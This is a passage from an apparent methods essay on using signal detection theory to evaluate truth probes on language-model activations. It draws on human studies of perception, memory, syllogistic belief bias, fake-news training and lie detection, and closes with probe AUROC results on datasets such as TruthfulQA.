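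The hardest case is when plausibility results from knowledge. A language model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability at least partly because it has learned where Paris is, so comparing only statements of equal plausibility removes some of what the probe is meant to detect. The statements that remain informative are false claims that look likely and true claims that look unlikely. These are unusual, and a model is most apt to be mistaken about them. Consider the earlier probe that reads a model's beliefs, applied only to plausible statements. If the model is right about 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones, the probe's d' is about 1.7. If the model is right about 95% of the true ones but only half of the false ones, d' is about 0.9, even though the probe reads beliefs equally well. At the extreme, a statement is plausible to the model exactly when the model believes it. The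 belief reader's d' within each stratum would then be 0, the same as the plausibility reader's, because both probes would be reading the same thing.

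## Experiments on human perception and memory

Signal detection theory predicts that changing the rewards or the frequency of signals will only move an observer along one ROC curve. In the standard test, an observer listens for a faint tone in noise over hundreds of trials. Between sessions, the experimenter changes how often the tone occurs, or how much a hit earns and a false alarm costs. In the early results that Green and Swets gathered in their 1966 book, the points from different sessions lay close to a single curve, although observers tended to move their criterion less than needed to maximize their earnings.

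In an experiment that J. D. Balakrishnan published in 1998, the signal appeared on half the trials in one condition and on a tenth of them in the other. People were less ready to report a signal when signals were rare, and the hit and false alarm rates from both conditions fell on the ROC curve for a d' of 1.5. An observer with that d' who made as few errors as possible would move c from 0 to 1.46, which would cut the hit rate from 77% to 24% and the false alarm rate from 23% to 1%. Payoffs shift the best c in the same way. If signals appeared on half the trials and a false alarm were penalized three times as heavily as a miss, the best c would be 0.73.

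### Whether the criterion moves at all

Balakrishnan nevertheless concluded from the confidence ratings that the theory was wrong. People gave each "yes" or "no" with one of seven levels of confidence, making 14 possible responses, so each condition produced a whole ROC curve. According to the theory, the two curves should have coincided, with the ratings at different points along them. Instead they crossed, and each had a peak at the boundary between "yes" and "no".

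The gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate is largest where the two distributions cross. If people had moved their yes/no boundary away from that crossing, the largest gap should have been at some other rating, but it stayed at the boundary in both conditions. Balakrishnan and MacDonald (2008) argue in *Decision criteria do not shift* that such effects of base rates and payoffs contradict the theory's basic assumptions. In their alternative account, the boundary may stay at the crossing point while the distributions change spread or shape.

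Weidemann and Mueller (2008), in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*, argue for a different explanation, that people apply their criteria inconsistently, and more so when rating confidence than when answering "yes" or "no". A simulation shows how this could produce the puzzling curves. Each simulated observer has a yes/no criterion that varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence criteria that vary with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4. All the criteria then move together by two units in either direction. When the two kinds of noise are equal, the ROC curves for the two directions coincide, as the theory predicts. When the confidence criteria are four times as noisy, the curves peak in the middle and cross, and the largest gap no longer shows that the criteria moved.

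Balakrishnan and MacDonald replied that response times are also evidence against a movable criterion, and that decision noise cannot account for this evidence. Weidemann and Mueller disagreed. The simulation shows that crossed curves are weak evidence against shifts in people's criteria, though it does not prove that the criteria shift. A later comparison of bias measures used Balakrishnan's own discrimination data from 1999. Every measure except one that he had devised showed that people had voluntary control of their bias.

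Most of this dispute does not affect truth probes, because researchers can see the scores. It would matter if a researcher built the ROC curve from a language model's ratings of its own confidence.

### An illusion that changes only the criterion

Even a clear change in c may not reflect a change in how an observer decides. The Müller-Lyer illusion makes a line look longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. Most researchers think the illusion changes what people see, and many would therefore expect it to change d'. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), simulated the illusion and found that it changed c but not d'.

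In the paper's simulation, ten observers each judged 1,000 lines, either 5 or 7 cm long, as "long" or "short". Perceived length varied around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. An observer answered "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 cm, whichever kind of tail the line had. The tails changed the perceived length by 13%, or about 0.8 cm for a 6 cm line, and the paper's diagrams shift both distributions by that amount. The values below follow from these settings. The last row shows an observer who sees the lines correctly but has lowered the cut-off.

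| Condition | Mean perceived lengths | Cut-off | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5 and 7 cm | 6 cm | .80 | .20 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lines look longer | 5.8 and 7.8 cm | 6 cm | .93 | .43 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Cut-off is lower | 5 and 7 cm | 5.2 cm | .93 | .43 | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The last two rows have the same hit and false alarm rates, so no formula that uses only those rates can distinguish the two observers. The value of c gives the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the distributions, so it can change when either the cut-off or the midpoint moves. When Witt and colleagues reran the simulation with a response bias instead of the illusion, they got similar values of d' and c.

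With the same noise, d' stays constant only if both distributions move by the same distance. If outward tails made each line look 13% longer and inward tails made it look 13% shorter, the means would be 2.26 cm apart with outward tails, giving a d' of 1.88, and 1.74 cm apart with inward tails, giving a d' of 1.45.

This was a simulation, but Witt and colleagues show that researchers have made the same mistake when interpreting real experiments. When two identical objects move towards each other and meet, people are more likely to report that they bounced, rather than passed through each other, if a sound plays at that moment. Grove and colleagues (2012) found that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it acted mainly on people's decisions. But they would have found the same result if the sound had made the objects look as though they bounced.

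In another illusion, a single flash looks like two when accompanied by two beeps. Several kinds of evidence suggest that people really see the second flash. Yet when Witt and colleagues reconstructed the measures from published accuracy scores, d' was about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two, while c fell from 0.62 to −1.04. (These values of c include the factor of −½, which Witt and colleagues omit.) A researcher who assumed that perception affects only d' would have attributed this illusion to response bias.

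A bias can also change d', depending on how the experimenter arranges the trials. Suppose every long line has outward tails and every short line has inward ones. The mean perceived lengths are then 7.8 and 4.2 cm, and d' rises from 1.67 to 3.0. With the tails reversed, the means are 6.2 and 5.8 cm, and d' falls to 0.33. The observer, the illusion and the cut-off are the same throughout. Plausibility changes a truth probe's scores in the same way when it is correlated with truth in the test set. Witt and colleagues point out that pairing rewards with the two kinds of stimulus would have the same effect on d', so even a change in d' may come from decisions.

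Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which half the trials contain no signal. A manipulation that affects only how the signal looks will move the signal distribution and leave the noise distribution in place, so d' changes. They say that a change in c can then only come from the decision. That is correct if c is measured from the mean of the noise distribution, but if c is measured from the midpoint between the two means, it also moves, by half as much as the signal distribution does. Truth probes rarely qualify for the exception, because false statements also have a topic and wording, and anything that raises the scores of true statements may raise theirs too.

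When a probe with a fixed threshold shows a criterion shift, we know the scores moved, but not why. The model may represent one set of statements as more likely to be true, or the probe's direction may also pick up a property unrelated to truth.

An experimenter can separate people's sensory biases from their decisional ones by changing what the responses mean. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* used a task with two symmetric alternatives and two sets of instructions that matched perceptions to responses differently. Suppose someone has a bias s towards seeing one alternative and a bias r towards one response. Their total bias is s + r under one set of instructions and s − r when the responses are swapped. Half the sum of the two measurements is the sensory bias, and half the difference is the decisional bias. Of 32 participants, 30 had sensory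 biases and 15 had decisional ones, so it would usually have been wrong to assume that a bias in choices came from the decision alone.

### Unequal variance in memory and vision

In a typical test of recognition memory, people study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and rate how sure they are that each word was on the list. The resulting z-ROC is usually close to a straight line, but its slope is about 0.8 instead of 1. The usual explanation is that studying increases the familiarity of some words more than others, so familiarity varies more among the studied words than among the new ones.

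The slope follows directly from the spread. Let new words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let studied words have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the threshold at t, z(FA) is −t and z(H) is (μ − t)/σ, which gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(FA)

The slope is 1/σ, so a slope of 0.8 means a σ of 1.25. Subtracting z(FA) shows how much d' depends on the threshold:

d' = μ/σ + t(1 − 1/σ)

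If σ and μ are both 1.25, d' is 1 + 0.2t:

| Threshold t | H | FA | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | .96 | .84 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | .84 | .50 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | .58 | .16 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | .27 | .02 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

All four rows could describe the same person with the same memory. If an instruction to be careful moved this person from the second row to the third, a researcher using d' would report a 20% improvement in memory.

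The usual remedy is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

d_a is 1.10 in every row of the table, and it equals d' when σ is 1. For two normal distributions, whatever their spreads, AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2), so AUROC is .78 in every row. Memory researchers collect confidence ratings because estimating d_a requires more than one pair of hit and false alarm rates. A single pair gives only one point on a graph, which cannot determine a slope.

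The same problem affects vision. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analyzed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. They estimated σ from confidence ratings, and again from response times by treating faster answers as stronger ones. The average σ was 1.52 from confidence and 1.43 from response times. The average d' was 1.85, which was 29% higher than the d_a from confidence and 36% higher than the d_a from response times. d' tended to be more inflated for stricter observers. The correlation between c and the excess of d' over d_a averaged .59 with confidence and .53 with response times.

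Unequal variance may not explain the whole excess. Miyoshi and colleagues note that confidence and response times often carry less information about accuracy than the standard theory predicts, which would also lower d_a. But wrongly assuming equal variance can still be a serious error. The same paper describes an observer with a σ of 1.5 and a d_a of 0.39, who can see the target somewhat better than chance. If the criterion is lenient enough that the hit and false-alarm rates are both about .84, this observer's d' is 0, and an experimenter could conclude that the person sees nothing.

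A difference in spread can also look like a response bias. Suppose the means are 2 apart for two observers, signals occur on half the trials, and both observers set the threshold that minimizes their errors. If σ is 1, the threshold is at 1 and c is 0. If σ is 1.5, the best threshold is at 1.09, giving a hit rate of .73, a false alarm rate of .14 and a c of 0.24. The second observer says "yes" on 43% of trials and looks cautious, although both follow the same rule. Rahnev has argued that people's response biases partly reflect how they encode what they sense, and Miyoshi and colleagues cite evidence that differences in σ account for variation in bias.

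A researcher can calculate the two standard deviations and d_a from a truth probe's scores, without extra data. Computing d_a again from the area, as √2 × z(AUROC), is a useful check. If the two values differ by much, the scores are not normally distributed, and AUROC is the safer number to report.

Neither number can replace the full curve at low false alarm rates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the example above has a hit rate of 19%, compared with 11% for an equal-variance probe with the same AUROC.

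### Forced choice between paired items

Someone looking for an extremely dim light may truthfully answer "no" on every trial. If the experimenter instead shows the light at the top or bottom of the display and asks where it was, the same person may be right well over half the time. In this task, called a two-alternative forced choice, the observer only has to judge which place has more evidence of a light, not whether there is enough evidence to say "yes".

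Anything that raises the evidence at both places by the same amount cancels out in the comparison. So does the difference in spread. If the signal is at the top, the top-minus-bottom difference has mean μ and variance 1 + σ². If it is at the bottom, the mean is −μ and the variance is the same. The two distributions that the observer has to tell apart therefore have equal spread even when the original ones did not, and an observer with no preference for either place is correct with probability

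Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) = Φ(d_a/√2)

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer picks which of two places contains the signal, and an unbiased observer's proportion correct equals the AUROC from the yes/no task. Observers may still favor one place, so experimenters put the signal in each place equally often and check the error rates for each place separately.

A probe can do the forced-choice task used in experiments on people. The researcher pairs each true statement with a false one about the same thing, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", scores them separately, and counts how often the true one scores higher. This requires only a dataset of matched pairs. Order can't affect the result when the statements are scored separately, but if both are in one prompt, the researcher should run both orders.

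Comparing true and false statements in pairs on the same topic helps more when scores vary more from topic to topic. Suppose the true member of a pair scores 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, and each topic adds its own offset to both members, with a standard deviation of 2 on the same scale. The true statement then scores higher in 86% of pairs, but the probe's AUROC over all the statements pooled is only .68, because most of the pooled comparisons are between statements from different topics.

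Pairing a true statement with a false one controls only for what the two have in common, and they often differ in plausibility. A probe that tracked only plausibility would still pick the true statement in most pairs where it is more plausible, and would usually be wrong where the false statement is more plausible. A forced-choice test therefore needs false statements that look at least as plausible as the true ones.

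Researchers have used versions of the forced-choice design without calling it that. In contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues average the probe's probability for the "Yes" version of each question with one minus its probability for the "No" version, and answer "Yes" if the average exceeds one half. This is equivalent to choosing the version with the higher probability. Bulut's comparison of attempts at the same math problem, in which the probe did no better than chance, is also a forced choice.

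### Choice probability

Neuroscientists who record from a single neuron can plot two ROC curves. One shows how well the neuron's firing distinguishes between stimuli. The other shows how well it distinguishes between the animal's choices on trials with the same stimulus. Kenneth Britten and colleagues introduced the area under the second curve in 1996 as the choice probability.

Researchers trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting, and recorded from neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Some displays had no overall direction, so the monkey had to guess. The researchers paired trials where the monkey chose a neuron's preferred direction with trials where it chose the opposite, and measured how often the neuron fired more on the first. If firing were unrelated to choice, the proportion would be .5. The average was about .55,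 a small but consistent relationship.

The equivalent test for a truth probe holds the statement fixed and checks whether the probe's score predicts the model's answer. A probe with a high AUROC for truth could still fail this test, since it may read information that the model encodes but does not use when it answers.

The experiment is awkward to run on a language model because a model that receives the same prompt twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whereas a neuron fires differently each time an animal sees the same dots. If the software then samples the answer from the model's output probabilities, the answers may differ while the probe's score stays the same, and the choice probability is .5 however important the probe's direction is. Researchers therefore have to introduce variation before the point where the probe reads the activations, for example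 by putting different examples ahead of the statement, rewording it, or letting the model write out some reasoning first and probing the activations after that.

The comparison must also be made within each statement. Suppose a model labels 90% of true statements TRUE and 90% of false ones FALSE, and a probe separates true from false statements with a d' of 2, but its score is unrelated to the model's answer for any given statement. The AUROC for predicting the model's answer is then .5 within each statement but .84 when all the statements are pooled, because true statements tend both to score higher and to be labeled TRUE.

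No truth probe seems to have a published choice probability in this strict sense. Bulut's within-problem AUROC has the right form, but it measures how well a probe predicts whether an attempt will succeed, not which answer the model will choose. Even a choice probability above .5 would not show whether the probe tracks truth or only plausibility. If the model's answers depend on plausibility, and rewording a claim makes it sound more natural, a probe that tracks only plausibility will predict the change in the answer.

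A choice probability also does not show that the neuron or probe direction causes the choice, because either may only be correlated with the actual cause. Neuroscientists test for causation by electrically stimulating neurons and checking whether the animal's choices change. Marks and Tegmark ran the analogous experiment on a language model by adding their probe directions to its activations, which shifted its TRUE and FALSE answers.

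## Experiments on how people judge arguments, news and lies

People who judge an argument or a news story often already have an opinion about what it claims, unlike an observer listening for a faint tone, and that opinion can conflict with the property they have to judge. Psychologists have studied this conflict most thoroughly with syllogisms, where logic determines the right answer and experimenters can vary believability separately.

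### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. The premises that all flowers have petals and that all roses have petals do not imply that all roses are flowers. Many people accept this argument anyway because they know the conclusion is true, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard popularized the standard experiment in 1983. It is a crossed design, in which valid and invalid arguments each come with believable and unbelievable conclusions. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable, while "some cigarettes are not addictive" is not. Either conclusion can be made to follow or not follow by swapping two terms in the premises, so the conclusion itself stays the same word for word. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing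 belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the rates at which people answered "valid" in the first of the 1983 experiments:

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

Validity made no difference to how often people accepted believable conclusions, but it raised acceptance of unbelievable ones by 38 percentage points. Most researchers concluded that people reason better about conclusions they do not believe. One explanation was that people accept believable conclusions and check the logic only when a conclusion looks wrong. Another was that an unbelievable conclusion prompts people to search for counterexamples. A few theorists predicted instead that unbelievable content would add to mental load and make reasoning worse. Nearly everyone agreed that belief changed how well people could tell valid arguments from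 invalid ones.

### The ROC reanalysis

In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this conclusion rested on a faulty measure. Researchers had subtracted the false alarm rate (FA, the share of invalid arguments called valid) from the hit rate (H, the share of valid arguments called valid), then compared the result for believable and unbelievable conclusions. H − FA measures sensitivity fairly only if becoming more lenient raises both rates by the same amount, which would make the ROC curve a straight line with a slope of 1. If the curve bends, as signal detection theory predicts, H − FA shrinks when people become very lenient, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

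Their second experiment tested this with 38 people, who judged 32 syllogisms each and rated their confidence in every answer. The first had used abstract syllogisms with no believable or unbelievable content. One group heard that 85% of the arguments were valid and another heard that 15% were, although the true figure was 50% for both. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, reprint the hit and false alarm rates, from which the last three columns follow:

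| Condition | H | FA | H − FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told 85% were valid | .79 | .67 | .12 | 0.37 | −0.62 |
| Told 15% were valid | .55 | .31 | .24 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Believable conclusions | .86 | .61 | .25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | .68 | .32 | .36 | 0.94 | 0 |

Believability changed H − FA by .11, which the older method would count as an effect on reasoning. But the instructions about base rates, which did not involve believability, changed it by .12. If d' had been 0.94 for believable conclusions, as it was for unbelievable ones, and only the criterion had moved, to −0.68, H − FA would have been .29. So the criterion alone accounts for about two thirds of the .11 difference. The rest corresponds to a difference in d' of 0.13, with a margin of error of about ±0.3 even if every answer is treated as independent.

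The confidence ratings were a better test than these single points. The ROC curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions were bent and lay close together, with the believable points further up and to the right. Dube and colleagues' model fitted as well as before when they forced it to use the same sensitivity for both kinds of conclusion, but worse when they forced it to use the same criteria. They concluded that belief bias is just a response bias.

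This does not overturn every older result. The 1983 rates give a d' of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. For believable conclusions, the false alarm rate was .92, so a d' of 1.30 would have required a hit rate of .997. The actual hit rate was .92.

Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 with a different model of the same data. The simplest version assumes that a person detects whether an argument is valid with probability r, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability g. The hit rate H is then r + (1 − r)g and the false alarm rate FA is (1 − r)g, so H − FA equals r and the ROC is a straight line. This model gives an r of .25 for the believable row of the table and .36 for the unbelievable row, so believability again appears to affect reasoning. We cannot tell from the four rates alone whether signal detection theory or the guessing model is right.

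Klauer and Kellen found that a fuller version of the guessing model fitted the data better and that, by its estimates, beliefs did affect reasoning. They also argued that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", without rating their confidence. *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013) reports that Dube and colleagues responded with simulations in which the guessing model was the more flexible of the two, so its better fit was weaker evidence than it seemed.

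Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, let people answer "I don't know" to avoid using confidence ratings or instructions about base rates. They gave eight syllogisms to each of 354 people online and analyzed the answers with a guessing model. The data favored an effect of believability on guessing by a factor of 16 to 232, depending on the effect size assumed beforehand. For the reasoning parameters, no factor in either direction exceeded 2, so even with a model from the rival camp, the evidence was clear only for an effect on responses.

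### Stronger arguments or a lower threshold

If the ROC curves coincide, people may be demanding less evidence for believable conclusions, or believable conclusions may make valid and invalid arguments seem equally stronger. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, note that the usual model cannot distinguish these explanations, just as Witt and colleagues found for the Müller-Lyer illusion. Analysts had set the average strength of invalid arguments to zero for both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and this choice alone made any equal shift in strength appear as a shift in the criterion. Singmann and Kellen also doubted that people change their criterion from one argument to the next, because memory experiments suggest that they often don't.

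Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, looked for a way to separate the two explanations. In their first experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In their second, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. If believable arguments merely seemed stronger, the authors reasoned, each group would place its threshold in the middle of whatever range of strengths it met, and the bias would disappear between groups. It did not:

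| Experiment | Conclusions | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Believable | .83 | .56 | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| Same people | Unbelievable | .71 | .37 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Separate groups | Believable | .82 | .58 | 0.71 | −0.56 |
| Separate groups | Unbelievable | .75 | .34 | 1.09 | −0.13 |

The criterion shift was about 0.4 in both experiments, and Stephens and colleagues took this as support for response bias. Their argument depends on people adjusting the threshold to the material. A student might instead start with a fixed idea of how convincing a valid argument has to be. If believable conclusions seemed stronger, they would then exceed that threshold more often, even for a student who never saw an unbelievable one. A truth probe's threshold is fixed in the same way, so we cannot use a between-groups test to find out why its c has changed.

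The d' values for the separate groups also differ by 0.37. Under the ordinary equal-variance model, this gap would be evidence that belief affects reasoning and not only the response. Stephens and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, in which confidence depends on a noisier version of the evidence behind the "valid" or "invalid" answer. Holding discriminability equal for believable and unbelievable arguments did not worsen that model's fit.

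### What averages conceal

Trippas and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the original answers of 993 people in 22 studies, including those of Dube and colleagues. They estimated sensitivity for each person and each form of syllogism, along with how much people, forms and studies varied. Average sensitivity (d_a) was .62 for believable conclusions and .67 for unbelievable ones, which corresponds to AUROCs of about .67 and .68. A true difference within .01 of zero was about seven times as probable after seeing the data as before. But the 95% interval around each average extends about .16 either way, so a modest difference remains possible.

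The reanalysis also restored support for using plain d' in this field. Dube and colleagues had concluded that scores for valid arguments vary more than scores for invalid ones, which would make d' depend on the criterion. When Trippas and colleagues pooled everyone in a study, the ratio of the two standard deviations for unbelievable conclusions was 1.21. When they allowed for differences between people, it fell to 1.09, with an interval that included 1. If some people are better reasoners than others, pooling their answers spreads out the scores for valid arguments even when no individual's scores vary more for valid arguments than for invalid ones.

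They confirmed this with an experiment that needed no confidence ratings. They showed 125 people two, three or four abstract syllogisms at once and asked them to pick either the only valid one or the only invalid one. Equal spreads imply a symmetric ROC, and if the ROC is symmetric, both tasks should be equally hard. With two syllogisms, people were right 64% of the time when looking for the valid one and 60% when looking for the invalid one. With three, they were right 43% of the time on both tasks, and with four, 38% and 34% respectively.

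An average difference near zero can also conceal opposite effects. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three problems whose obvious answers are wrong. (If 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need for 5 widgets? Not 5 days but 100.) Trippas and colleagues split them into those who solved at least one problem and those who solved none:

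| Group | People | d', believable | d', unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one problem | 111 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none | 71 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more reflective people reasoned considerably better about conclusions they did not believe, as the older theories had predicted. The others reasoned only slightly better about conclusions they did believe. Trippas, Handley and Verde had already found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not simple ones, and that the effect disappeared under time pressure and among people with low cognitive capacity. "Just a response bias" is therefore too strong as a general claim, although it describes the average person in these experiments rather well.

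Forced-choice experiments give a further reason to think so. Trippas showed people a valid and an invalid syllogism side by side, both with the same conclusion. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no effect of belief when both arguments were fully visible. When people could view only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions. Response bias cannot easily explain that result, because the two conclusions in each pair were equally believable. The effect evidently depended on how people compared the arguments, and it is not obvious which version is closer to ordinary reasoning.

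### Training people to spot fake news

Misinformation researchers ran into the same problem when they tested games meant to help people resist manipulation. In the online game *Bad News*, players pose as fake news producers and learn common manipulation techniques. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. Researchers call such training inoculation because the designers hoped a small dose of manipulation would work like a vaccine. Studies typically asked people to rate the reliability of news items before and after playing, and reported that ratings of fake news fell.

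Doubting everything would also make those ratings fall. Suppose fake items have an average believability of 0 and ordinary true items 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Before the game, a player calls an item true if its believability exceeds 0. Afterwards, the player requires more than 0.75 but is no better at telling true items from fake ones. The table also includes obviously true news, with an average of 3.

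| Items called true | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 50% | 23% |
| Ordinary true news | 93% | 77% |
| Obviously true news | 99.9% | 99% |

A researcher who tested only fake news would report that the game had cut belief in it by more than half. A researcher who compared fake news with obviously true news would see almost no loss of trust in the true items, and might conclude that players had become selectively skeptical. The loss of trust is clear only with ordinary true items. Even with those items, H − FA rises from .43 to .55, which looks like better discernment although d' stays at 1.5.

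The first large study of *Bad News*, which Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden published in 2019, included the obviously true item that President Trump wanted to build a wall between the United States and Mexico.

*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five earlier studies, using the reliability ratings to plot ROC curves much as Dube and colleagues had used confidence ratings. Where the true and fake items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination, but players became more willing to call any item false.

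Whether such a shift helps depends on how much of the news is fake. The imaginary player's accuracy rises from 72% to 77% on a test with equal numbers of true and fake items, but it would fall from 91% to 77% if 95% of the items were true.

In 2024, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues published a response, *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, whose title gives the main result. Feedback is a plausible remedy because players learn when they have wrongly rejected a true story. A later meta-analysis by Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The meta-analysis addresses a broader question than the 2023 reanalysis, which concerned two particular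 games, so they could both be right. It is good evidence that inoculation can work, but it does not correct the results of a study whose true items were too easy.

### Human lie detection

People are poor at telling from someone's words and manner whether they are lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true messages but only 47% of lies.

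If true messages are the signal, the hit rate is .61 and the false alarm rate is .53, so d' is 0.20 and c is −0.18. The AUROC would be about .56 under the standard model. The lean towards "true", which psychologists call truth bias, hardly affects accuracy when d' is this low. Moving c to 0 would leave accuracy at 54%.

A shift in bias can still make training look effective. If a course moved these judges' criterion from −0.18 to +0.18, they would catch 61% of lies instead of 47%, but they would believe only 47% of true messages instead of 61%, and their accuracy would not change. Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin (2002) found a similar pattern in *"He's guilty!"*, which compared police investigators and trained participants with untrained people. Training and experience were associated with more judgments of deceit but not with better discrimination. However, a meta-analysis by Hauch and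 colleagues (2016) found that training produced a small to moderate gain in overall accuracy. The gain came mainly from catching more lies, so the criterion still needs checking.

### Applying these designs to probes

Truth and plausibility are harder to vary independently than validity and believability, because a plain statement of fact has no premises that a researcher can change while keeping its wording the same. A researcher can get closer to the syllogism design by putting the deciding facts in a passage before the statement, so that the same sentence is true after one passage and false after another. This tests whether the probe tracks what the passage implies, which may differ from what the model learned in training.

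Having crossed the factors, it is tempting to compare accuracy on the easy cases, where truth and plausibility agree, with accuracy on the cases where they conflict. Neuroscientists made this comparison with syllogisms and linked the difference to activity in the right prefrontal cortex, which they interpreted as the resolution of conflict between logic and belief. Rotello and Heit showed that the comparison measures response bias. Accuracy on agreeing cases is the average of the hit rate for believable conclusions and the correct rejection rate for unbelievable ones. For conflicting cases, the pairing is the other way round. Writing B for believable and U for unbelievable, and subtracting, gives

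agreeing accuracy − conflicting accuracy = ½[(H_B + FA_B) − (H_U + FA_U)]

With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the gap in accuracy between cases where believability and validity agree and cases where they conflict equals how much more often people say "valid" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones. In Dube and colleagues' second experiment, accuracy was 77% on agreeing cases and 54% on conflicting ones, although the ROC analysis found no effect of belief on sensitivity.

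This can make a probe's results badly misleading. The mixed reader from earlier has a score that rises by 2 with truth and by 2 with plausibility. With its threshold in the middle, it is 98% accurate where truth and plausibility agree and 50% accurate where they conflict. Its d' is 2 at each level of plausibility, so it is sensitive to truth, but its 50% accuracy on the conflicting cases could be mistaken for proof that it ignores truth. Its AUROC on those cases is also .50, because the implausible truths and plausible falsehoods have the same average score. A researcher should instead plot a separate ROC curve for each level of plausibility and mark the probe's actual threshold on each curve.

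The dispute over straight and bent ROC curves does not apply to probes, since researchers can plot a probe's full curve. The idea that a criterion shift is a failure to follow instructions does not apply either. Participants in a syllogism experiment know they should ignore believability, whereas a probe may have made fewer errors in training by using plausibility.

Trippas and colleagues describe two people who both have a d' of 1. One is cautious, with a hit rate of .31 and a false alarm rate of .07, and the other is lenient, with rates of .84 and .50. Averaging their rates gives .57 and .28, and a d' of only 0.76. Averaging hit and false alarm rates over probes from different layers or training runs will underestimate the probes' sensitivity in the same way if their thresholds differ. Researchers can avoid this by calculating d' or AUROC for each probe first and then averaging.

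## Probe scores on ordinary sets of true and false statements

Truth probes do very well on the labeled datasets researchers usually test them on. Lee and colleagues tested this with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets that contain both accurate and hallucinated replies. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial contain conversations on factual topics. Each model read a prewritten reply, and the probe scored the model's activations at the last token.

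Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of .952, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.4 under the standard model, across nine combinations of model and dataset. Without the penalty, the average was .928. A small neural network came within .002 of the penalized probe in all nine combinations. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, AUROCs ranged from .865 to .979, and larger models mostly scored higher.

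### Converting the scores to d'

Projecting the activations onto the difference of class means gave a lower average AUROC of .834, which corresponds to a d' of 1.37 by the standard conversion, √2 × z(.834). Lee and colleagues also report the distance between the two class means along that direction, which ranged from 1.16 to 1.69 standard deviations and averaged 1.52. Under the standard model, this distance would equal d' and would predict the AUROC exactly. The table compares the predicted AUROC with the measured one, averaged over the three models.

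| Dataset | Replies | Distance between means | AUROC predicted from distance | AUROC measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 1.65 | .88 | .82 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 20,000 | 1.59 | .87 | .87 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 1.32 | .82 | .82 |

The conversion works well for two datasets and badly for TruthfulQA. Non-normal scores are an obvious possible cause, because Lee and colleagues' tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations. Tests on thousands of replies can reject normality over trivial departures, but some of these departures were not trivial. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a completely flat one, went as low as −1.1.

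Even so, the effect on d' is modest. If both distributions were flat, an AUROC of .834 would correspond to a separation of 1.47 standard deviations instead of 1.37. Flat distributions with TruthfulQA's separation of 1.65 would have an AUROC of .86, so their shape probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Another possible cause is that the distance was measured on the same replies used to set the direction, which would make it too large.

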